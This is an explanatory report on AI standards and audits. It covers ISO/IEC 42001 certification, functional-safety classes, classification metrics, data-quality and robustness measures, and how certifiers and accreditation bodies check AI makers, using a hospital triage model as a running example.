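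SC 42 plans more parts of the 42119 series. ISO's 2026 list still showed the parts on red teaming (testers deliberately trying to make a system misbehave) and on systems that generate text as new projects. In its 2025 plan, ISO/IEC JTC 1 put a part on systems that keep learning after release at least five years away. But the introduction to ISO/IEC 42001 lists such systems as needing special consideration, so companies have to manage them long before SC 42 expects to standardise how to test them.

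### Functional safety

IEC 61508 covers electrical and electronic systems that keep people safe, such as a circuit that stops a machine when somebody opens its guard. Engineers work out how much this safety function must reduce the risk and assign it one of four safety integrity levels (SILs), each with a range of permitted failure rates. A SIL 1 function that acts only occasionally may fail between one in 100 and one in ten of the times it is needed. At SIL 4, the range is one in 100,000 to one in 10,000. For functions that operate continuously, SIL 4 allows fewer than one dangerous failure per 100 million hours.

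These rates are the closest thing to a pass mark in any of the older standards discussed here, but they are hard to apply to AI. They cover random hardware failures, such as a relay wearing out. For design mistakes, including software bugs, IEC 61508 prescribes development methods that become more rigorous at higher levels. A model's wrong answer doesn't fit either category well, because no component has broken and the developers may have followed every prescribed step. Comparing the triage model with these rates would therefore mislead a hospital. Its first setting misses one urgent patient in ten, just outside the range for SIL 1, and its more sensitive setting misses one in 50, which is within it.

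Engineers would also struggle to establish such low rates by testing. To show with 95% confidence that a function fails less than once in 10,000 uses, they would need about 30,000 representative trials without a failure, and the hospital's test set has only 100 urgent patients.

TR 5469 classifies AI by how it affects safety and by how well engineers can assure it. It does not try to calculate failure rates for AI. In an online guide to the report, Nemko, a testing and certification company, lists the lack of a quantitative link to safety integrity levels (SILs) among its limitations.

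The first scale runs from usage level A to usage level D. Suppose a factory wants to use a camera and an AI model to stop a robot when a person comes near. At level A, the model is part of the safety system, and at A1 it can automatically decide to stop the robot. At level B, engineers use AI only while developing the system. At level C, the AI is outside the safety function but can affect it indirectly, for example by planning the robot's route, which changes how often the robot has to stop. At level D, engineers have separated the AI from the safety function thoroughly enough that it cannot affect it.

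The second scale has three classes. Existing safety standards are sufficient for Class I. For Class II they cover only part of what is needed, so engineers have to add other methods. For Class III, the report states that no suitable methods were known when it was published. A Class III model is therefore acceptable under the scheme only at level D, where it has no influence on safety. A single product can contain more than one class. The code libraries beneath a neural network may be Class I, but the trained network is more likely to be Class II or III.

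For Class II models, the Bureau of Indian Standards' edition of TR 5469 explains how to link the test data to the hazards engineers have identified. If one hazard is a worker crouching behind a pallet, the data must include crouching workers. The data must also cover reasonable variations, such as poor light or unusual clothing, and be large and diverse enough to support a conclusion. The results must stay stable when the picture changes in ways a person would ignore.

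Even then, engineers cannot treat each hazard separately, as they often can in conventional software by adding a safeguard against one hazard and testing it independently of the others. If they add pictures of crouching workers to a model's training data, for example, the model may become worse at recognising people who carry ladders. The report also warns that a single metric can hide safety problems. A model could correctly classify 99.9% of pictures but miss most of the crouching workers, if there were few of them in the data.

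One way to address this is to limit what the AI can do. Engineers can put a conventional supervisor around the model, so that a light barrier stops the robot even if the model detects nobody. The AI may then reduce unnecessary stops while the older technology provides the protection. This seems the most practical approach in the report, but it helps only where a simple device can detect the danger. It would not help with the triage model, because a light barrier could not detect a wrong assessment of a patient.

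TR 5469 is only a Technical Report, so the draft TS 22440 series is meant to supply requirements. The first part contains the requirements, the second gives guidance, and the third gives worked examples. All three had completed a committee draft ballot by mid-2026, according to ISO. ISO/IEC JTC 1 plans to hold joint ballots with the IEC subcommittee responsible for functional safety and with Europe's JTC 21, then publish the series and possibly convert it into an International Standard.

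### Can a certified company still sell a poor model?

It can, because ISO/IEC 42001 lets the company set its own targets. The hospital needs to know whether this is a rare loophole or whether certification generally reveals little about products.

Research on ISO 9001 offers some indirect evidence. Charles Corbett, María Montes-Sancho and David Kirsch compared certified, publicly traded manufacturers with similar uncertified firms in *The Financial Impact of ISO 9000 Certification in the United States* (2005). Financial performance improved more at the certified firms, although the size and timing of the effect depended on the choice of comparison firms. David Levine and Michael Toffel studied nearly 1,000 California companies for *Quality Management and Job Quality* (2010). Companies that adopted ISO 9001 were more likely to survive than similar companies that did not, and the survivors'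 sales and employment grew faster. Their injury rates fell slightly, but their total injury costs did not.

These findings suggest that certification is a sign of a healthier business, but they do not show that it improves products. Sales might grow because large customers require a certificate. Well-run companies may also be more likely to seek one, and researchers can match companies only on what they can observe. A more direct study would compare defects or, for ISO/IEC 27001, security breaches, but the results would still be hard to interpret, since a certified company might report more breaches because it is better at noticing them.

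Defenders of management standards can reply that a product test is also limited, because a laboratory examines only one version of the triage model on one set of patients. If the company retrains the model in the spring, or the hospital starts to admit more elderly patients, the laboratory's figures may no longer hold. A working management system should detect the change, trace its cause and correct it. CEN's draft on software quality similarly treats trustworthiness as both a continuing process within an organisation and a set of properties that a system should have.

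ISO/IEC 42001 is also meant to work alongside other standards. An annex in the Bureau of Indian Standards' edition recommends combining it with standards for particular sectors, such as ISO 13485 for medical devices. The annex also says that using it with ISO 9001 can greatly increase customers' confidence in an organisation or an AI system, but gives no evidence that this confidence would be justified.

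The defenders are right that somebody has to keep checking a model after its release, but their reply is weaker on what the company should check it against. TS 25058, on AI quality, has no thresholds, and TR 5469, on AI safety, has no failure rates for AI, so the company must choose its own figure unless a law, a contract or a sector standard supplies one. A hospital that wants to judge that choice needs to see the criteria and the test results as well as the certificate. ISO/IEC 42001 requires the company to make its list of necessary controls available to interested parties only "as appropriate", so the hospital would be wise to ask for these records in the contract.

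## Which AI metrics and test methods have been standardised, and what do they specify?

If the hospital obtains the maker's test results, it must still work out what the figures mean and whether the maker tested the model fairly. SC 42 has published more on this for classification, which means sorting cases into categories, than for any other task. It has also covered data quality and the robustness of neural networks, but its standard for evaluating language systems is still a draft.

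### Metrics for classification

The most detailed of these documents is ISO/IEC TS 4213, which SC 42 issued as *Assessment of machine learning classification performance* (2022). The Bureau of Indian Standards published an identical edition, *Assessment of Machine Learning Classification Performance* (2023).

Most of its metrics start from a confusion matrix, a table that compares a model's answers with the true ones. Suppose the maker of the triage model also sells a model that detects sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection, and tests it on 1,000 patients, 50 of whom have sepsis. The model finds 40 of them and wrongly flags 60 other patients.

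| | Patient has sepsis | Patient does not have sepsis |
|---|---|---|
| Alarm | 40 true positives | 60 false positives |
| No alarm | 10 false negatives | 890 true negatives |

The main metrics are ratios of these four counts:

- Accuracy is the share of all patients whom the model classifies correctly: (40 + 890) / 1,000 = 93%.
- Precision is the share of alarms that are correct: 40 / (40 + 60) = 0.40.
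- Recall, another name for sensitivity, is the share of sepsis patients whom the model finds: 40 / (40 + 10) = 0.80.
- F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, an average that stays low if either of them is low: (2 × 40) / (2 × 40 + 60 + 10) = 0.53.

A program that never raised the alarm would miss every case of sepsis but still be right about 950 of the 1,000 patients. Its accuracy would be 95%, higher than the model's 93%. ISO/IEC's text therefore advises against comparing models by accuracy unless the classes are reasonably balanced.

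F1 avoids this problem because it leaves out the true negatives, so the program that never raised the alarm would score zero. But it treats precision and recall as equally important, which is why the triage setting that missed more urgent patients had the higher F1 score. TS 4213 includes an adjustable version, in which β expresses how much more recall matters than precision:

Fβ = (1 + β²) × precision × recall / (β² × precision + recall)

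The same sepsis model, tested on the same patients, scores 0.67 when β is 2 and 0.44 when β is 0.5.

All these figures also depend on a threshold. A classifier typically gives each patient a score between 0 and 1, and somebody decides how high the score must be for the patient to be flagged. The receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve plots recall at every threshold against the false positive rate, which is the share of healthy cases that the model wrongly flags. In one example in TS 4213, a threshold of 0.9 catches 68% of positive cases and wrongly flags 2% of negative ones. Lowering it to 0.3 catches 96% but wrongly flags 14%.

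The area under this curve (AUROC) summarises the model's performance across all thresholds in one number. A perfect model has an area of 1, and random guessing gives 0.5. The area is also the probability that a randomly chosen patient with sepsis gets a higher score than a randomly chosen patient without it, counting ties as half.

That probability does not depend on how common sepsis is, but precision does, as the triage example showed. If half the patients had sepsis and the model's recall and false positive rate stayed the same, the ROC curve would not change, but precision would rise from 40% to about 93%. ISO/IEC therefore consider AUROC poorly suited to unbalanced data. They recommend the area under the precision-recall curve when the positive class is rare or especially important.

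When a model chooses among more than two classes, the developer also has to decide how to combine the results for each class. TS 4213 gives the example of a model that sorts 4,964 cases into three classes, with F1 scores of 80%, 92% and 20%. The average is 64% if each class counts equally, but 88% if each counts in proportion to its size, because the class with the worst score is also the smallest. A developer could correctly call either figure the model's F1 score. The specification lets the developer choose the averaging method but requires them to report a basis for the choice.

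### What the maker has to report

A useless model can score well on any single metric. If a standard required only accuracy, the program that never raised the alarm would beat the sepsis model. If it required only recall, a program that flagged every patient would score 100%. A model could also score 100% on precision by flagging one obvious case and missing the other 49.

A standard therefore has to specify what the maker must report. With all four counts from the confusion matrix, the hospital can calculate any of these metrics at that threshold and weight each kind of error as it sees fit. It also needs to know how the maker chose the patients and decided who had sepsis.

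TS 4213 ends with a reporting list that covers most of this. The list includes the source, size and composition of the training and test data, how the developer established the true answers and how reliable they are, and the counts of right and wrong classifications at representative thresholds. It also includes the hardware, the software and the model's speed.

However, the specification introduces the list with "should", so it is only a recommendation, and a maker could leave out the confusion matrix and still comply. The specification uses "shall" for a much smaller set of facts, mainly the number and distribution of test samples, any use of hardware acceleration, and the reasons for choosing certain metrics.

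Suppose the maker reported only that 50 of the 1,000 patients had sepsis and that the model was 93% accurate. The hospital could work out that the model made 70 errors, but not how many of those were missed sepsis cases, which could be anywhere from none to all 50.

Even the full confusion matrix leaves some uncertainty, because 50 sepsis patients is a small sample. A 95% confidence interval for the model's recall, a range that allows for chance in which patients were in the test, runs from about 67% to 89%. TS 4213 describes several statistical tests for judging whether a difference between models could be due to chance. It recommends that developers report whether they used any, but says experts have not settled which tests are best for which situations.

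The specification also includes corrections for making many comparisons. If a developer compares its model with 20 equally good rivals, using independent tests with a 5% false-positive rate, the chance of finding at least one false difference is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64%.

### How to handle test data

The rules on test data are stricter. A developer who compares several models must test them all on the same data, and the test data must not overlap with the training data. The developer must not adjust a model's settings using any information from the test set, or change the test environment during the assessment.

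A developer can follow these rules and still produce an inflated score. ISO/IEC give the example of a model meant to distinguish native from non-native Spanish speakers, using several recordings of each person. If recordings of the same person appear in both the training and test data, the model may recognise the voice instead of the accent. Similarly, if the hospital admitted a patient three times, no record would appear twice, but the model might have learned that patient's unusual blood results. Keeping all of a person's data in one set prevents this. TS 4213 recommends designing evaluations to prevent such leaks but does not require it.

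Another problem comes from how people collect the data. If every picture of a cat is sharp and every picture of a dog is blurred, a model can tell them apart by sharpness alone. Intensive care staff might record blood pressure to one more decimal place than staff on other wards, and the sepsis model could learn to rely on the extra digit.

The labels treated as true answers may also be unreliable. TS 4213 suggests measuring agreement between the people who label the data with a statistic such as Cohen's kappa, which subtracts the agreement expected by chance. Suppose two doctors each diagnose sepsis in 50 of the 1,000 patients, but never in the same patient. They agree on the other 900, so their raw agreement is 90%. But their kappa is slightly below zero, so their labels are unsuitable for testing a model.

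Developers with little data often use cross-validation. They divide the data into, say, ten parts, train a model on nine and test it on the tenth, then repeat this until each part has served as the test set. They then usually train the final model on all the data. ISO/IEC caution that the cross-validation score does not assess this final model, which is the one the hospital would buy.

### Beyond classification

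ISO/IEC 4213, the planned successor to TS 4213, adds regression, clustering and recommendation, according to the AI Standards Hub. Regression predicts a quantity, such as how many hours a patient will wait for a bed. Clustering groups similar cases without using predefined classes. Recommendation picks items a user is likely to want.

These tasks need different metrics because an estimated waiting time is rarely exactly right and the size of the error matters. Suppose a model's forecasts for four patients are wrong by one, one, one and nine hours. The mean absolute error, the ordinary average, is three hours. The root mean squared error, which gives large errors more weight, is about 4.6 hours. A hospital that could tolerate small errors but not a nine-hour one would probably prefer the second metric.

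### Data quality

ISO/IEC 5259-2 concerns the data used to develop an AI model. According to BSI's *Data quality measures*, it covers a data quality model, a set of measures and guidance on reporting the results. The other five parts of the series cover topics such as terminology, management and governance.

The work builds on SQuaRE, the family of software quality standards that also includes ISO/IEC 25059. Natale's *Data and Dataset Quality for Artificial Intelligence Systems* describes the work as extending the concept of data to datasets. This matters for machine learning because a dataset can contain hardly any elderly patients even when every record in it is correct.

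Completeness is one of the simplest properties to measure. The European Telecommunications Standards Institute (ETSI), a standards body that works alongside CEN and CENELEC, gives a formula for it in ETSI's *Development and identification of Data Quality Metrics* (2026):

C = Σᵢ Σⱼ Iᵢⱼ / (N × M)

Here N is the number of records and M is the number of values each record should contain. I is 1 if a value is present and 0 if it is missing. In ETSI's example, a factory has five records of a pump, and each should contain a time, the pump's identity, a temperature, a vibration reading and a pressure. Three of the 25 values are missing, so completeness is 22/25, or 88%.

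All three missing values are sensor readings, so if the factory counted only sensor readings as required, completeness would be 12/15, or 80%. The formula is exact, but the result depends on what the factory decides the data are for.

ETSI's report defines 18 data-quality metrics. *18 ways to check whether data can be trusted for AI* (Markovic, 2026) sorts them into four groups: basic properties (such as accuracy and consistency), usability, fairness, and privacy. ETSI tried the metrics on two public datasets. One contains 20,631 rows of aircraft engine readings that NASA simulated. The other contains 32,561 training records from the 1994 US census, which researchers use to predict whether a person earns more than $50,000 a year.

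| Metric | Dataset | Result | What ETSI checked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | Engines | 100% | Whether 192 readings from one sensor stayed close to their own average |
| Timeliness | Engines | 99.4% | How many of 1,000 simulated transmissions arrived within 100 milliseconds |
| Traceability | Engines | 75% | Whether the documentation covered four items |
| Completeness | Census | 99.1% | How many values were missing |
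| Label quality | Census | 100% | Whether 153 people with large capital gains had the "high income" label |
| Coverage | Census | 100% | Whether each of five racial categories appeared |
| Anonymity | Census | 100% risk | Whether age, race, sex and country could single out one person |
| Representation bias | Census | 0.36 | Women's rate of high income divided by men's |

The trials show that people can calculate the metrics, but several of the scores mean less than they seem to. ETSI measured accuracy by comparing a sensor's readings with their own average, so a sensor that always read ten degrees too high would also get 100%. The label check covered fewer than one record in 200. A dataset with a single Black person could still get full marks for coverage.

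A developer cannot tell from the bias score whether the data are wrong or the society they describe is unequal. In the census data, about 11% of the women and 31% of the men had high incomes. ETSI notes that people often treat a ratio below 0.8 between two such rates as a warning sign, but the ratio here would be just as low if the data recorded a real difference in incomes perfectly.

ETSI acknowledges that its metrics depend on context. For instance, it could not check the accuracy of the incomes without something like tax records. The engine documentation lost marks partly because some units were unclear. ETSI's own report is evidence of this, since it gives the same temperature range, 640 to 645, in degrees Celsius in one place and degrees Rankine in another, and 640 degrees Rankine is about 82 °C.

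ETSI recommends turning the definitions in this Technical Report into a Technical Specification and developing standard test procedures for the formulas. According to Markovic, the working group has also built an open-source tool that scores datasets on all 18 metrics.

### Robustness

A model built with good data can still give wrong answers when its inputs contain small errors, such as a number mistyped by a nurse or a reading from a thermometer that has drifted. The ISO/IEC 24029 series covers how to assess neural networks' robustness to such errors. NorwAI's *ISO/IEC standardization of AI*, a guide from a Norwegian research centre, describes six steps: set robustness goals, plan the tests, run them, analyse the results, interpret them, and compare them with the goals.

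Assessors can use statistical methods, formal methods, or empirical methods, which rely on trials and observation. Part 1 of the series gives an overview, Part 2 covers formal methods, and Part 3, still a draft, covers statistical methods.

A simple model can show the difference between formal and statistical methods. Suppose it adds two points for each degree of temperature above 37 °C and 0.05 points for each heartbeat per minute above 80. It raises an alarm if the total is more than 3. A patient with a temperature of 38.5 °C and a pulse of 110 gets 4.5 points.

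An assessor using a formal method specifies how wrong the readings might be and calculates the worst case. If the temperature could be off by 0.3 °C and the pulse by ten beats per minute, the lowest possible score is 3.4. The assessor has therefore proved, without testing any combination of errors within those limits, that the model will raise the alarm for all of them.

Now suppose the errors could be as large as 0.5 °C and 15 beats. The calculation then gives a lowest possible score of 2.75, so the alarm can fail. An assessor using a statistical method would instead try random errors and count the failures. If all errors within the limits are equally likely, about 1% of them prevent the alarm, so an assessor who tried 100 would miss the problem about a third of the time.

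As with safety functions, more trials without a failure would support a claim of a lower failure rate, but only if errors in the hospital followed the same pattern as those in the test. The extra trials also would not rule out a rare failure that an attacker could find by searching for it.

A formal proof does rule out such failures, but only within the limits that the assessor specified. It also usually shows only that the answer is stable, so if the model was wrong about a patient to begin with, the proof shows that it will stay wrong. Proofs are much harder for a large neural network, because the software has to track the range of possible values through many layers. The calculated range is often wider than the true one, so the software may fail to prove something that is true. Statistical methods are easier to apply to large models, because the assessor only needs to be able to run the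 model.

### Benchmarking at different levels of strictness

Nobody would want to apply all these methods to every AI system, so ISO/IEC TR 42106 examines ways to match the tests to the system. Its introduction contrasts two systems that estimate people's incomes. A company uses a simple formula to target advertisements, and a bank uses a large neural network to decide on housing loans.

The report defines a benchmark as a "reference point against which comparisons can be made". Benchmarking means comparing things with each other or with such a point. This is broader than what AI researchers usually mean by the word. Its meaning also varies within standards work. While preparing the 2024 draft, ISO/IEC collected 14 definitions from fields such as facility management and drinking water.

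The draft discusses three ways to match tests to systems. Management standards such as ISO/IEC 42001 require an organisation to assess its own risks. Classification schemes put systems into risk classes with different duties. The third approach, levels of specification, would give each level of potential harm a table listing quality characteristics and the standards to use for each characteristic.

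ISO/IEC tried the first two approaches on three examples. In each one, the draft identifies a risk and then looks for a suitable benchmark in ISO/IEC 42001:

- A company recommends training courses to about 120,000 employees. The recommendations may be biased, but ISO/IEC 42001 does not specify a measure such as precision for each group of employees.
- A customer service chatbot may misunderstand ambiguous questions or ones that mix languages. A useful benchmark would be the average number of prompts needed to recover from a misunderstanding, but the standard does not include one.
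- A hospital system recommends sequences of care, and these may suit some hospitals better than others. The standard does not call for a comparison of patients' satisfaction with treatment across hospitals.

The draft concludes that existing approaches are necessary but not sufficient. Risk classes do not fill the gap, because they mostly lead the organisation back to the same kind of risk assessment. They can also be too crude to determine whether a system is forbidden. Using a German five-class scheme, the draft places the hospital system in either class 4 (high risk) or class 5 (forbidden).

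Levels of specification would be more precise, but they are far from ready. The 2024 draft's sample table for low-risk systems has 64 cells, one for each combination of eight quality characteristics and eight actions. Only five cells name a standard, and two of those name 4213. According to the draft, any set of levels could also require arbitrary boundaries, because potential harm varies continuously.

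Some of the gaps are in the metrics themselves. For example, F1 and AUROC don't reflect how many alarms staff can act on. The sepsis model raised 100 alarms, but if doctors had time to check only 20 patients, the hospital would care most about how many of the 20 highest-scoring patients had sepsis, which neither metric measures.

### Language systems

The confusion matrix is least useful for systems that write text, because two good answers may have few words in common. SC 42 is developing ISO/IEC 23282 with the ISO committee on language and terminology. According to the AI Standards Hub, the standard specifies how to evaluate language systems by measuring the quality of their results.

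The 2024 draft of TR 42106 lists some common metrics for this kind of work, including ROUGE, which applies the F1 score to the words or phrases that a summary shares with a reference text. Suppose a doctor's reference summary is "The patient has no fever". The summary "The patient has a fever" matches four of the five words and scores 0.8 on single words, although it reverses the meaning. "Temperature is normal" is correct but scores zero because it shares no words with the reference.

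A standard for language systems could require human graders or a rubric, but it would then have to specify who grades and how. In September 2025, ISO/IEC JTC 1 planned to move ISO/IEC 23282 to the enquiry stage within about a year. By June 2026, the comment period on the committee draft had ended, but the draft had not reached that stage.

### Where the documents stand

The stages below come from ISO's list as of June 2026, except for those of the ETSI report and TR 42106, which had been published by July.

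| Document | Type | Stage | What it measures | Does it set a pass mark? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ISO/IEC TS 4213 | Technical Specification | Published, under revision | Classification models | No |
| ISO/IEC 4213 | Draft International Standard | Start of enquiry | Classification, regression, clustering and recommendation | None in its scope |
| ISO/IEC 5259-2 | International Standard | Published | Data | No, organisations have their own objectives |
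| ETSI TR 104 180 | Technical Report | Published | Data | No, but it mentions 0.8 as a common warning level for bias |
| ISO/IEC TR 24029-1 | Technical Report | Published | Robustness of neural networks | No, assessors set goals |
| ISO/IEC 24029-2 | International Standard | Published | Robustness, by formal methods | No, assessors set goals |
| ISO/IEC 24029-3 | Draft International Standard | Enquiry ballot closed | Robustness, by statistical methods | None in its title |
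| ISO/IEC TR 42106 | Technical Report | Published | Nothing directly; it reviews ways to choose benchmarks | No |
| ISO/IEC 23282 | Committee draft | Comment period closed | Results of language systems | None in its scope |

None of the published documents sets a general pass mark, and nothing in the titles and scopes of the drafts suggests that they will. Only two of the six published documents are full International Standards. The committees have made the most progress on measures that count something definite, such as wrong labels, empty cells or changed decisions, and less on measures of written answers, where people first have to agree on what makes an answer good.

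## How is an AI audit carried out, and who checks the auditors?

The maker of the triage model can use the metrics in TS 4213 to measure how well the model sorts patients. An auditor who certifies the maker to ISO/IEC 42001 works mainly from the company's records and interviews with its staff, and may finish without seeing the model classify a patient. Certifiers of any management system follow ISO/IEC 17021-1, and ISO/IEC 42006, published in July 2025, adds requirements for those that certify AI management systems. The *Artificial Intelligence Management System (AIMS) Documentation Review Report* (2026), a checklist from India's National Accreditation Board for Certification Bodies (NABCB), sets out many of the clauses of both standards.

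### From application to certificate

The maker first applies to a certification body, describing its own sites, staff and processes, listing any outsourced work, and naming any consultant who helped it build the management system. The certifier needs the consultant's name to avoid judging its own advice. Under ISO/IEC 42006, it may not advise its ISO/IEC 42001 clients on managing AI, information security, data protection or risk. It also may not carry out their internal audits, even under another name such as "inspection". During the certification audit, it can point out that the maker's process for testing updates could be better, but it can't recommend a particular fix.

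The certifier then reviews the scope. The maker might want to certify only the team behind its triage model, not the one behind its sepsis model. The certifier must make sure the scope includes all significant processes and risks relevant to the AI system. If the triage model runs on another company's servers, for example, the maker's risk assessment has to cover that arrangement. A hospital that wants to buy the sepsis model should check the scope, because a certificate limited to the triage team would not apply to the team that built the sepsis model.

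Before the audit, the certifier also has to ask whether the maker will withhold anything confidential, such as source code or raw data. If the certifier decides it can't audit the management system adequately without this material, the audit can't take place until the two sides arrange access. A maker can therefore withhold patient data and still get a certificate if the certifier thinks the other evidence is good enough.

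The length of the audit depends partly on how many people work on AI. The final draft of ISO/IEC 42006 (ISO, 2025) includes a count of the people involved in the AI life cycle and a list of factors for adjusting the audit time. Sensiba's *Calculating Headcount for ISO/IEC 42001 Audits*, a guide from an audit firm, explains that people who also do other work are counted in proportion to the time they spend on AI. A maker with ten full-time AI staff and 20 people who each spend a quarter of their time on AI would have a headcount of 15. The adjustments matter a lot because headcount is a crude guide to risk. A team of five could run a model that sorts every emergency patient in a country.

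ISO/IEC 17021-1 divides the initial audit into two stages. In stage 1, the auditor reviews the documents and judges whether the company is ready for the main audit. The certifier LRQA's *ISO 42001 Client Information Note* describes a stage 1 visit that usually lasts two days. After an opening meeting, the auditor discusses the company's business context and direction with top managers. The auditor uses what they learn during the visit to plan stage 2.

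In stage 2, the auditor checks whether staff do what the documents describe. ISMS.online's *How Long Does ISO 42001 Take*, a software vendor's guide, lists interviews with the people responsible for controls, walkthroughs of how the company develops and maintains its AI systems, and checks on its risk and impact assessments. The initial audit covers every control in scope, according to the Cloud Security Alliance's *What to Expect in the ISO 42001 Certification Process*, but the auditor usually has time to read only some of the records for each one.

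Suppose the maker changed its software 200 times last year and skipped the required test for ten of those changes. An auditor who picks 20 of the changes at random has about a one-in-three chance of missing all ten.

If the auditor finds an untested change, they record a nonconformity, which is a failure to meet a requirement. A nonconformity is major if it casts doubt on whether the management system can achieve its purpose, and minor otherwise. One forgotten test might be minor, whereas having no procedure for testing updates would probably be major. According to ISMS.online, the company must close any major findings from stage 1 before stage 2 begins and have a plan for the minor ones. ISO/IEC 42006 requires the certifier to schedule extra time for evaluating corrective actions where necessary, so that this work does not reduce the normal audit time.

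Staff at the certification body who did not take part in the audit then review the report and decide whether to grant the certificate. The reviewers need much the same AI knowledge as the auditors. The person who makes the final decision can be more of a generalist, as long as someone else has reviewed the report.

The certificate lasts three years. It must identify which version of the statement of applicability (the maker's list of controls) the certifier relied on, and state that it does not authorise the maker to label products, processes or services. The maker can mention in a leaflet that it has a certified management system, but it can't print the certifier's mark on the product or its packaging.

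The certifier returns for a surveillance audit at least once a calendar year, and the first must come within 12 months of the certification decision. Each takes two to five days or more, according to the Cloud Security Alliance, and about a third as long as the initial audit. That implies an initial audit of roughly six to 15 days, or longer for a large company. On surveillance visits, auditors often check only a sample of the controls. A recertification audit follows in the third year, before the certificate expires.

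Between visits, the maker must promptly tell the certifier about changes that could affect the management system. The examples in ISO/IEC 17021-1 include new owners, new senior managers and major changes to processes, but not a new version of a product. If the maker replaced the triage model under its usual procedures, it might not need to tell the certifier until the next visit.

### What the auditor reads and does not test

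ISO/IEC 42006 requires the auditor to determine whether the management system is effective, whether the maker has identified the controls it needs, and whether it has achieved the objectives it set for the system. The auditor therefore has to do more than check that documents exist. If one of the maker's objectives is a sensitivity of 90%, for example, the auditor needs evidence that the model reached it.

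That evidence normally comes from the maker. The auditor can read the test report, ask who labelled the patient records, and check that the version in the report is the one on sale. But the auditor does not run the model on new patient records, so mistakes in the maker's labels could easily go unnoticed. The auditor also does not certify that the maker obeys the law. ISO/IEC 17021-1 notes that a management system audit "is not a legal compliance audit".

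An audit team needs to be able to trace signs of serious harm back to the part of the management system that failed. Suppose hospitals complain that the model has missed several strokes since its last update. The auditors should be able to work out whether the problem lay in the choice of test data, the approval of the update or the handling of earlier complaints. This is probably where auditing a company's processes is most useful, because a laboratory could measure the fall in sensitivity but would not learn why nobody at the company had noticed it.

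### Who checks the certifier?

ISO/IEC 42006 sets minimum qualifications for auditors. Each needs an education equivalent to a university degree, at least four years of full-time work in information technology or data protection, and at least one year of work related to AI. Each also needs 24 hours of training and recent experience of ten audit days or three management system audits. The audit team as a whole must know about machine learning, software development, the client's line of business and all the controls in ISO/IEC 42001.

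One year is not much experience of AI, although the team can bring in technical experts for advice. The rules for team leaders are also looser at first. For up to two years after the year of publication, a leader can replace the required experience of three ISO/IEC 42001 audits with three information security audits, so someone can lead an AI audit after learning the job on another subject. Some such concession was hard to avoid, since few people could have audited AI management systems before companies started to build them.

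An accreditation body checks whether the certifier meets these requirements. In NABCB's checklist for the document review, for example, the certifier names the internal document that addresses each clause, and the assessors enter "yes" or "no" and add comments. Accreditation staff can also watch the certifier's auditors at work with a client. A certifier may seek accreditation from more than one body. BSI (2025), which also publishes British standards, announced in November 2025 that the United Kingdom Accreditation Service had accredited it to certify companies to ISO/IEC 42001. It already held accreditation from the Dutch body, Raad voor Accreditatie.

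The maker pays the certifier, which gives the certifier a reason not to be too strict. Two standards set rules for certifiers but don't change who pays. ISO/IEC 17021-1 is meant to limit the pressure to be lenient by requiring the certifier to examine its sources of income, document threats to its impartiality, and consult interested parties, such as its clients' customers or consumer organisations, without letting any one interest dominate. ISO/IEC 42006 also bans certifiers from outsourcing AI audits to other organisations and requires them to hold insurance, or an alternative, in proportion to their clients' turnover.

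### Testing a model and certifying a product

Neither the certifier nor the accreditation body has to measure the triage model, so a hospital that wants independent evidence about it needs a different kind of assessor.

| Standard | Who follows it | What they assess | What the hospital would get |
|---|---|---|---|
| ISO/IEC 17025 | Testing laboratories | A particular version of the model | A report of test results |
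| ISO/IEC 17065 | Product certifiers | The model as a product | A certificate for the product |
| ISO/IEC 17021-1 and 42006 | Management system certifiers | The maker's processes | A certificate for the maker |
| ISO/IEC 17011 | Accreditation bodies | The laboratory or certifier | A reason to trust the assessor |

A laboratory that follows ISO/IEC 17025 must show that its staff are competent and its methods are valid. It could run the triage model on patient records that the maker has never seen and report a sensitivity of 90%, with its uncertainty. A product certifier decides whether the product meets stated requirements, often using a laboratory's results. It may then let the maker put a mark on the product, which an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate alone does not permit.

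The two kinds of certification can work together. ISO (2025) explains in the introduction to ISO/IEC 42006 that a product certifier can use a company's ISO/IEC 42001 certificate to avoid repeating checks. For the triage model, the certifier might accept the certificate as evidence of how the maker handles updates and spend its time on the test results.

Product certification requires a scheme, a set of rules about what to assess, how to assess it and how often to repeat the assessment. The draft standard ISO/IEC 42007 is meant to provide what ISO calls a "high-level framework and guidance" for developing and operating schemes for AI. SC 42 is preparing it with CASCO, ISO's conformity assessment committee, and the draft has reached the enquiry stage. The German comment period ended on 3 November 2026, according to DIN's *ISO/IEC DIS 42007* (2026). DAkkS, Germany's national accreditation body,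 expects the standard to give scheme providers practical guidance on the particular demands of AI.

An association of hospitals could use this guidance to set up a certification scheme for triage models, but it would probably still have to choose the metrics and the pass mark itself. It would also have to define what it was certifying, because ISO/IEC 42007 does not define how to describe the system under assessment, according to a proposal for a further standard on BSI's website. Two certifiers could therefore issue certificates for a product of the same name after one had examined only the trained model and the other had also examined the alarm threshold, the hospital's record software and the nurses who respond to the flags.

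### Why AI audits reach different conclusions

Verma, Padh and Thelisson (2025) argue in *Can AI be Auditable?* that AI auditors mostly lack the established tools, metrics and training that financial auditors can draw on, and often lack adequate records as well. Developers who work on several projects at once tend to see documentation as slow and optional. If nobody wrote down why a developer had removed 300 patients from the training data, one auditor might accept an engineer's recollection and another might record a nonconformity. Companies also carry out internal audits in different ways and seldom share the results, so outsiders have little chance to compare them.

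*Actionable Meta-Requirements for AI Robustness Auditing* (Owotogbe, Nasiri and colleagues, 2026) describes how an auditor judges whether test results and other evidence are sufficient to support a claim about a system's robustness. Auditors can differ over which changes to the system's inputs or surroundings to consider, how severe those changes should be, which data and metrics to use, and what result is acceptable.

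For example, suppose the triage model's sensitivity drops from 90% to 87% when nurses mistype some of the readings. Given the same test results, an auditor who requires a sensitivity of at least 85% would pass the model, but one who allows a drop of no more than two percentage points would fail it.

The scope of an audit can matter just as much. An auditor who examines only the model would not notice that the hospital's record software sometimes fails to send it the patient's blood pressure. Auditors also get different kinds of access. With "black-box" access, they can only give the model inputs and observe its outputs. With "white-box" access, they can also inspect its internal workings. "Outside-the-box" access covers material such as code, documentation and the company's own test results. An auditor with this access might discover that the company had run a test five times and published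 the best result.

To find out what an audit framework should cover, Owotogbe and colleagues searched 2,890 records and drew 43 requirements from the 74 studies that met their criteria. They asked 128 practitioners to rate each requirement. About 81% of the ratings indicated agreement or strong agreement, and 41 of the 43 requirements received strong support. The practitioners' comments led to a 44th requirement, which nobody has yet rated, on components and suppliers outside the developer's control.

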